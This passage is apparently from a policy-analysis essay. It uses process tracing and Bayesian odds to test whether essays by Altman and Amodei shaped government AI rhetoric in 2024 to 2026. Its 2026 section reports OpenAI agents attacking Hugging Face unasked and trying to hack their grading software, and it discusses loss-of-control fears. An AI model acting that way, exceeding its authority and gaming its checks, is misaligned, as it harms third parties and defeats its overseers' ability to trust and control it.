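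People who see real competition can cite Ó hÉigeartaigh's own earlier work. *An AI race for strategic advantage* (Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2018) warned about race language but said it "also reflects real shifts in strategy", including China's announcement of its ambitions. *How China Caught Up on AI—and May Now Win the Future* (Campbell, 2026) argues that China is betting on scale, speed and practical use, and that this may decide the contest. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* points to Chinese robotaxis in cities around the world and to companies preparing to make humanoid robots by the thousand.

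*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) sets out a different reply, from the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. He thinks AI may soon speed up its own development so much that a lead of a few months could be decisive. On his view, Beijing could still become a formidable rival by mobilising later, even though it hasn't made AGI a priority today. Government plans are also imperfect evidence of what companies intend. The head of Alibaba, one of China's largest technology firms, has said that AGI is now the company's main goal.

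Both sides can be largely right, because they are partly describing different contests. China and the United States compete over chips, products and military technology, but there is little evidence that the Chinese state is racing to build AGI. Graylin takes roughly this position in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*. He considers the competition real but warns against basing a strategy on an incomplete account of it.

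If Ó hÉigeartaigh is right, company leaders had more influence on Washington than the essays alone suggest, but most of it came before the essays. Altman made his pitch to the intelligence officials seven years before *The Intelligence Age*. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) observes that both Altman and Amodei have argued that a more democratic world depends on democracies developing AGI first. The two may have amplified the competition frame by making the race more respectable among people who would have distrusted a defence contractor.

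### Tests for a causal claim

Political scientists often use *process tracing* to explain a single event. They set out the steps by which a cause would have produced the event and look for the evidence each step should have left. The American political scientist Stephen Van Evera distinguished four tests by how much passing strengthens a hypothesis and how much failing weakens it.

A hypothesis must pass a *hoop test* to remain plausible, but passing doesn't prove it. For example, a murder suspect must have been in town on the day of the murder, but so were thousands of other people. Passing a *smoking-gun test* nearly proves the hypothesis, while failing weakens it only a little, since most murderers are not found holding the weapon. A *straw-in-the-wind test* makes the hypothesis slightly more or less likely. A *doubly decisive test*, such as clear film of the crime, confirms one suspect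 and clears the others, but historians of policy rarely have such strong evidence.

Hoop tests and smoking-gun tests differ in how likely the trace is to exist if the hypothesis is true and if it is false. In a hoop test, to use illustrative figures, those chances might be 95 per cent and 50 per cent. Finding the trace multiplies the odds in favour of the hypothesis by 95/50, or 1.9, while establishing that it doesn't exist multiplies them by 5/50, or 0.1. In a smoking-gun test, the chances might be 20 per cent and 1 per cent. Finding the trace then multiplies the odds by 20, while establishing that it doesn't exist multiplies them by 80/99, or about 0.8.

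R1 could not have caused the revocation of Biden's order, because the decision came before R1. Nor could the essays have started France's change of agenda, which was already under way when they appeared. Both explanations fail a hoop test, a condition that an explanation must meet to be true but that isn't enough to confirm it. The essays pass this test as a cause of the new policy in Washington, because they came before it, but so do the election and many unrelated events.

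The Republican platform is close to conclusive evidence of the election's effect on Biden's order, because the party had put the decision in writing before it took power. Comparable evidence of the essays' influence would be a draft of Vance's speech with a passage marked as coming from Altman. The European Commission's reply about von der Leyen's forecast comes closest, but press accounts of it do not name an essay.

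### A worked example with odds

Bayes' rule gives a way to combine several pieces of evidence. It starts with the odds of a hypothesis before the evidence and multiplies them by a *likelihood ratio* for each piece. The ratio is the probability of seeing the evidence if the hypothesis is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the hypothesis is false:

final odds = starting odds × first ratio × second ratio

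probability = final odds ÷ (1 + final odds)

The hypothesis is that the essays helped drive the shift as a whole, and the alternative covers every other possibility. The numbers below are illustrative and come from judgement, not measurement.

Odds of 1 to 1 mean a 50 per cent chance that the essays were a driver of the shift. The first piece of evidence is that France changed its agenda before the essays appeared. Suppose the chance of this was 20 per cent if the essays were a driver and 80 per cent if they were not. The ratio of these two chances is 20/80, or 1/4.

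The second piece of evidence is that the best-known lines of the Paris speeches contain no distinctive phrase from the essays. Politicians often adopt an idea without its wording, so suppose the chance of finding no phrase was 45 per cent if the essays helped drive the shift. Suppose it was 90 per cent if they did not, because a speechwriter might occasionally have borrowed a striking phrase anyway. The ratio is 45/90, or 1/2.

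Someone more sympathetic to the driver hypothesis could choose ratios closer to 1. France was only one country, so its early change might have had a 40 per cent chance even if the essays were a driver, and still 80 per cent if they were not. The chance of finding no borrowed phrase might have been 72 per cent if the essays were a driver and 90 per cent if they were not.

| | Harsher ratios | Gentler ratios |
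|---|---|---|
| Starting odds | 1 | 1 |
| France changed early | × 1/4 | × 1/2 |
| No distinctive phrase found | × 1/2 | × 4/5 |
| Final odds | 1/8 | 2/5 |
| Probability that the essays were a driver | 11 per cent | 29 per cent |

Both versions make the driver hypothesis less likely than it was at the start, but 29 per cent is too high to dismiss.

Finding a borrowed phrase would change the result considerably. With the harsher figures, the chance of finding one is 55 per cent if the essays were a driver and 10 per cent if they were not, a ratio of 5.5. The final odds become 1/4 × 5.5, or about 1.4. With the gentler figures, the ratio is 28/10, or 2.8, and the final odds are also about 1.4. Both sets of figures therefore give a probability of about 58 per cent that the essays were a driver. A thorough search of speeches and drafts could be more useful than further argument about the dates.

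The biggest danger in such a calculation is counting the same evidence twice. The commission's report, the name of the summit, Bouverot's interview and Pouget's analysis all largely reflect one early change of priorities in Paris. Treating them as four independent pieces of evidence with a ratio of 1/4 each would reduce the odds to 1/256, a probability of about 0.4 per cent. Once an analyst knows that France changed early, it is hardly surprising that the organiser talked about the change and an observer noticed it, whether or not the essays mattered elsewhere. The later pieces of evidence should therefore have ratios close to 1.

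The two ratios in the table may also overlap. French officials who had settled their message by July 2024 had less need to borrow from an essay that appeared in September, so the lack of borrowed phrases in Macron's speech partly repeats the evidence about France's agenda. The evidence from Vance's speech is more independent, because his government had not yet come to power when the essays appeared.

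France's early change is also weak evidence about Washington, so a calculation for the United States alone would give it a ratio near 1 and use the Republican promise of July 2024 instead. If that promise was a third as likely under the driver hypothesis as under the alternative, and the ratio for the missing phrases stayed at 1/2, the final odds would be 1/6, or a probability of about 14 per cent. However, the promise was to repeal Biden's order, so it is weaker evidence about whether the essays influenced how the new officials talked about AI after repealing it.

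## Whether governments followed when the leaders returned to warnings in 2026

Amodei published a run of increasingly urgent warnings in 2026, and in September Altman agreed with him that the most advanced AI companies should slow down. The leaders' tone was now changing in the opposite direction from 2024 and 2025, which makes 2026 a useful second case. If the leaders drove the change in governments' tone, officials should have sounded more worried after the warnings appeared, and if the leaders reflected it, officials should have become worried first. If a common cause affected both groups, both should have changed their tone soon after the same events, and 2026 had several alarming ones.

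### From disclosure to a slower pace

In late January, Amodei's *The Adolescence of Technology* presented the central image of *Machines of Loving Grace*, a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", as a threat. He asked readers to suppose that 50 million people more capable than any Nobel Prize winner appeared somewhere in about 2027, and to assess them as a national security adviser would. They might turn on everyone else, help terrorists, serve a dictator or put most people out of work. In 2024 he had used much the same forecast to explain how quickly medicine could advance. Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, based on an advance copy, quoted his hope that the essay would "jolt people awake", so officials could easily have learned of it without reading its 38 pages.

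His requests in January were modest. He wanted laws requiring developers to disclose how they test their models, and a ban on selling chips and chip-making machines to China. He thought stronger rules should wait for "stronger evidence of imminent, concrete danger than we have today".

By June, Amodei believed the evidence had arrived. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he called for qualified outsiders to test the largest models for four risks: cyber attacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government would be able to block a model that failed, much as the Federal Aviation Administration can ground an unsafe aircraft. His main example of the new danger was Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that had shown how seriously such systems could threaten computer security.

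Three months later, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier* and asked the whole industry to slow down. His reasons were that AI had begun to speed up its own development and that in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. He feared that a similar swarm could take over the internet within six to twelve months.

He proposed three steps. Each leading developer would give outside evaluators the same kind of access that employees have, which Anthropic promised to do at once. Companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress, with help from their governments. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones. He was not asking anyone to stop training models, and he still thought a pause had "made little sense" in 2023. He wrote that the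 models of that time were so weak that learning about alignment from them would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

| Text | Harm | Severity | Request to governments | Rival | Share on risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Machines of Loving Grace*, October 2024 | Repression by autocracies, unequal access, people with no economic role | Authoritarianism "too terrible to contemplate" | A coalition of democracies to take the lead | Autocracies, including China | 10 to 15 per cent |
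| *The Adolescence of Technology*, January 2026 | AI that escapes control, weapons of mass destruction, seizure of power, job losses, destabilising side effects | "Existential danger", attacks that could kill millions | Disclosure laws, no chips for China, limits on state surveillance | The Chinese Communist Party first, then democracies that misuse AI | Nearly all |
| *We Must Pace the Frontier*, September 2026 | Loss of control, cyber attacks, bioterrorism, economic disruption | "Catastrophic" | Require outside evaluators, help companies agree on limits, negotiate with autocracies | "Authoritarian powers", above all China | Nearly all |

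The table makes Amodei's change look larger than it was, because he kept warning governments throughout 2025. His requests did grow during 2026. Within eight months he went from asking for disclosure to asking for compulsory tests and then for slower development, and he justified each move by citing a recent event. His essays were therefore partly reactions to events, which makes it harder to treat them as an independent cause of what governments did next.

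In the January essay, Amodei also gave his own explanation of the earlier shift. "The pendulum has swung," he wrote, and opportunity was now driving many political decisions. He blamed a backlash against sensational warnings in 2023 and 2024, when some people had demanded extreme measures without the evidence to justify them. He did not blame abundance essays, though he had written one himself. He may know better than most how officials received it, but he also had an obvious reason to prefer an explanation that blamed others.

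### Altman between doom and optimism

Altman changed less than Amodei, and he expressed the change in short remarks rather than an essay. In an interview for Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances*, given at a meeting of G20 innovation ministers in North Carolina in early September, he condemned both "doomerism" that people use to gain power or impose a worldview and "blind optimism" that ignores the risks.

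Federal officials had just reviewed Astra, OpenAI's next model, before its release. Altman stressed that the review was voluntary, "but we of course did it", and said that such cooperation would matter more as models improved. In May 2025 he had told senators that compulsory approval would be disastrous. The two positions are compatible, but he had moved from warning against government scrutiny to praising it.

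He also said he had expected Congress to pass a "basic framework" after his testimony in 2023. He said it had not done so because the technology was moving fast and was difficult to regulate without slowing innovation. He did not mention that OpenAI had spent part of 2025 asking the federal government for protection from state AI laws.

After Amodei's September essay, Altman wrote that he agreed "we need to pace the frontier". According to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, he promised that OpenAI would admit outside evaluators too. Musk also endorsed the essay, but he doubted that research itself would slow down and suggested that companies could keep new capabilities from the public instead. The Indian Express's *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes Altman as saying that pacing had been a main topic at OpenAI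 "in recent weeks". If so, the attack by OpenAI's own agents had probably changed his mind before he read Amodei's essay.

### Official language before the break-ins

The leaders' statements and the main official responses came in this order:

| Date in 2026 | Company leaders | Governments |
|---|---|---|
| Late January | Amodei publishes *The Adolescence of Technology* | |
| February | | Participants in the New Delhi summit adopt a declaration |
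| June | Amodei asks for compulsory testing | Trump has already signed an order giving government a slightly larger role |
| By 1 July | | White House proposes a national framework without new regulators |
| July | OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face | |
| Early September | Altman criticises both doomerism and blind optimism | US officials promote AI to G20 ministers |
| 12 September | Amodei asks for a slower pace, and Altman agrees | Trump refuses within days |
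| 23 September | Altman and Amodei brief the UN Security Council | |
| 25 September | | United States announces an incident channel and talks with China |
| 29 September | Six companies sign the White House accord | Trump signs it too |
| November | Amodei outlines a law | |

In February, governments were still speaking mainly of opportunity. India hosted the fourth summit in the series and called it the AI Impact Summit. *AI Impact Summit 2026* (Bhavsar, 2026) lists the New Delhi Declaration's subjects, including economic growth, science, wider access to AI resources, and secure and trusted systems. *India-AI Impact Summit concludes with adoption of New Delhi Declaration* (News On AIR, 2026), from India's public broadcaster, describes a consensus on using AI "for economic growth and social good". The declaration was not binding, and Fortune (2026) judged the week strong on investment but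 weak on commitments.

The United States and Britain both endorsed the New Delhi Declaration, although they had refused to sign in Paris. The number of endorsements varies by source and date. Bhavsar gives 88 countries and international organisations, Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit* (2026) gives 89 countries and the EU, and Vikaspedia's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* gives 91 countries and organisations.

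The declaration is a poor test of Amodei's influence, because he published his January essay less than a month before it. The Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026) is a revised draft that officials circulated while the number of signatories was still blank. It opens with the same sentences about shared benefits as the final version that NewsX (2026) printed. Diplomats had evidently agreed on at least the preamble before the leaders arrived, as they had with the Paris statement before *Three Observations* appeared.

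The months from February to June allow a fairer test, and the evidence from Washington is mixed. By the start of July the White House had proposed a national framework for AI legislation. AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026), an entry in a collection of AI policy documents, describes it as overriding state AI laws and promoting innovation without new regulatory bodies, though this description is a machine-generated summary that no editor had reviewed. The framework was close to what OpenAI and Google had requested in March 2025 but far from what Amodei wanted, since the disclosure rules he had praised in January were state laws.

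By Amodei's account, Washington had started to shift towards his position before the July attack on Hugging Face. In January he had complained that many American policymakers saw nothing to worry about. In June he wrote that many were becoming more open to action, and he thanked the Trump administration for an executive order that moved "incrementally" towards a greater role for government.

The driver hypothesis predicts this sequence, since the January essay came first. But Mythos Preview had also alarmed people in the meantime, and Amodei credited the model, not his essay. His account is mildly persuasive because he could have claimed some of the credit as an author, though he also had an interest in crediting a model that Anthropic built.

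### The break-ins as a confounder

The attack on Hugging Face is a confounder because it could have moved both company leaders and officials. OpenAI's agents attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the software grading their work. Anthropic had its own incidents to disclose. These failures gave Amodei a reason to write his September essay and gave officials a reason to worry about AI whether or not they read it.

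The weeks between the attack and the essay help separate the two causes, because officials could then react only to the break-ins. At the G20 meeting in that period, Howard Lutnick, the American commerce secretary, shared the stage with Altman and Jensen Huang of Nvidia, and ministers spent two days hearing how the United States hoped to lead the world in AI. Huang warned them against messages based on fear and said the worst outcome was to be "left behind", and Axios reported that many of them nodded.

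So the opportunity frame still appeared on an official American platform after a public failure of AI safety. The administration had a voluntary scheme for examining some models before release, which could give officials access for up to 30 days, but it did not plan to publish the scheme. Without a creation date, it is unclear whether the administration set up the scheme in response to the events of July or to Mythos Preview.

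Huang's remarks also show that company leaders did not all give the same message in 2026. A minister who repeated Huang's warning about being left behind would have been following an industry leader as much as one who repeated Amodei's warning. The claim that leaders influence governments is therefore a prediction only if it specifies which leaders.

Mint reports in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains why we must slow the pace* that Amodei published his essay days after Anthropic researchers had warned that AI "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Alberto's view in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* is that one researcher's resignation had already made safety a mainstream concern. Any credit for a change in official language after 12 September has to be shared among the essay, the resignation and the break-ins.

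### A refusal and then an accord

The first official reactions to *We Must Pace the Frontier* were hostile. Trump rejected a slowdown, the essay's main request, saying that "whoever wins AI wins", according to Alberto. Axios reported that he considered a strong, smart president the only guardrail AI needed. The *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, described the proposal as an attempt to hold back Chinese AI and preserve an American monopoly.

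The Associated Press reported that Altman and Amodei took their concerns to the UN Security Council on 23 September. The invitation shows that governments were willing to listen, but the two executives' remarks are not evidence of how officials themselves talked about AI.

Two days later, after Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, the United States announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and further talks with China about AI. These measures resemble Amodei's third step, and he later welcomed them. But governments usually prepare a state visit for much longer than two weeks, and the Chinese government would hardly have agreed to talks because of the essay if it shared the *Global Times* view of it. A shared fear of incidents like July's explains the measures at least as well as the essay does.

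The White House Accord on Super Intelligence followed on 29 September. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* lists the company signatories as Pichai, Amodei, Zuckerberg, Musk, Huang and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Brockman had joined Altman in proposing an international inspectorate in 2023, but this accord was one page of voluntary promises. Each company would monitor its own models, have an internal team check that the monitoring worked, bring in an outside auditor or evaluator, and put an independent board committee in charge of the results.

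The dates offer some evidence that the essay had influence. Trump signed more than two months after the attack on Hugging Face but only 17 days after Amodei published. The outside evaluator also looks like Amodei's first step. In November, Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the accord had advocated similar measures.

The accord offers less in its details. Amodei had asked for evaluators with permanent, employee-like access, whereas the signatories agreed only to work with an "external auditor or evaluator". Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that they named no common auditor and no standard method of testing. Altman had already proposed outside audits in February 2023. On the second step, the companies promised to meet regularly and develop standards, but not to limit the speed of progress. The government also did not gain the power to block a model,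 which Amodei had requested in June.

One clause of the accord does point to a specific source, which is what had gone wrong in the summer. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) reproduces the clause, a promise that companies will ensure their models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". Somebody who had read only the news could have written it. Basu's *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026) likewise presents the accord as Washington's response to a run of safety failures.

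It is also unclear how far the accord counts as government language, because the companies' leaders signed it beside the president and much of the text consists of their promises. Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the industry's "tremendous self-policing". The same day he vowed not to "stifle" AI and ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in official usage. The White House explained the new term by saying that today's systems "amplify human ingenuity and unlock new forms of creativity". Trump was using the term to boast, whereas OpenAI's leaders had used "superintelligence" in 2023 to argue for inspections.

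Officials thus added safety to their talk of opportunity and competition. David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility", as if the matter were closed, while Amodei called the accord only "a start".

### What the second case supports

The January essay comes closest to testing the effect of an essay alone, because Amodei published it before Mythos Preview had alarmed anyone and before the break-ins. In the following months, New Delhi produced another declaration about growth, and the White House proposed a framework without new regulators. This counts against a strong version of the driver hypothesis, in which a prominent essay is enough to change official language.

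The simplest version of the reflection hypothesis fits no better. Amodei was warning about catastrophe in January, when by his own account many American policymakers still denied any risk, so he was hardly following them. The common-cause hypothesis fits 2026 best. Amodei raised his demands after Mythos Preview and again after the attack on Hugging Face, and Washington took a small step after each. The leaders may also have supplied the remedy, which would fit the amplifier hypothesis. An administration that needed to respond to the break-ins could pick outside audits from a list the companies had already drawn up and leave out the request to slow down.

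However, the failure of a warning in 2026 doesn't show that an optimistic essay must have failed in 2024. Governments probably already want the abundance such an essay describes, whereas slowing down would require them to give something up. The leaders also differed in political standing. Altman had launched Stargate beside Trump in January 2025, while Amodei was by 2026 a "MAGA bogeyman", in Basu's phrase. Officials could also dismiss Amodei as self-interested, since Anthropic was preparing to go public and, in its prospectus, projected a path to a $2 trillion valuation and warned investors of "existential risks to humanity". Alberto notes that some readers took the September essay for marketing.

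The governments' weaker response in 2026 could be due to the message, the politics or the nature of the shock, and these causes can't be separated by comparing only two periods. In 2024 and 2025 the leaders wrote hopefully, a friendlier American government took office, and a Chinese model frightened Washington into talking about competition. In 2026 the leaders wrote fearfully, that government was still in power, and American models broke into American companies. Nearly all the evidence from after February also comes from Washington, so it reveals little about how Paris, London or Brussels would have reacted to the same essays.

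Amodei's November essay may eventually provide a clearer test. He outlined a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a slower pace at the frontier, and speed limits to stop AI from taking over its own development completely. Many proposals include audits, and governments can endorse them easily. Fewer include a legal speed limit on self-improving AI, which an administration that wants to win a race would find hard to accept. If such a limit appeared in a government bill, it would be much better evidence of Amodei's influence than anything in the accord.
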